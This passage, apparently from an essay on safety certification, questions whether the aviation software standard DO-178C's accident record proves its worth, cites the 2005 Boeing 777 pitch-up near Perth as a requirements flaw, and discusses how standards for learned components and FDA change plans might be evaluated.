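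The accident record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the standard contributed, because airliners also benefit from redundant computers, trained crews, regular maintenance and independent accident investigators. Manufacturers have followed DO-178C or its predecessors for decades, so there is no comparable fleet built without them. Nobody can tell from the accident record whether the strictest coverage rule prevents anything that the next strictest wouldn't.

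The way investigators classify faults also makes verification look more effective than it is. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up sharply because its software used readings from a sensor that had already failed. The crew landed safely, so the event does not count as an accident. Australian investigators found that nobody had tested this combination of conditions because the test requirements had not included it. The fault therefore counts as a flaw in the requirements, not as a failure of verification.

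The standards for learned components are too recent to have an accident record. Researchers cannot judge them by DO-178C's record, because they drop or replace some of the objectives that distinguish DO-178C. The FDA's change plans may allow the first useful comparison. Researchers could compare recall rates for AI-enabled devices with and without a plan, as they have for devices with and without clinical validation. They would have to account for the likelihood that manufacturers who apply for a plan are more careful.
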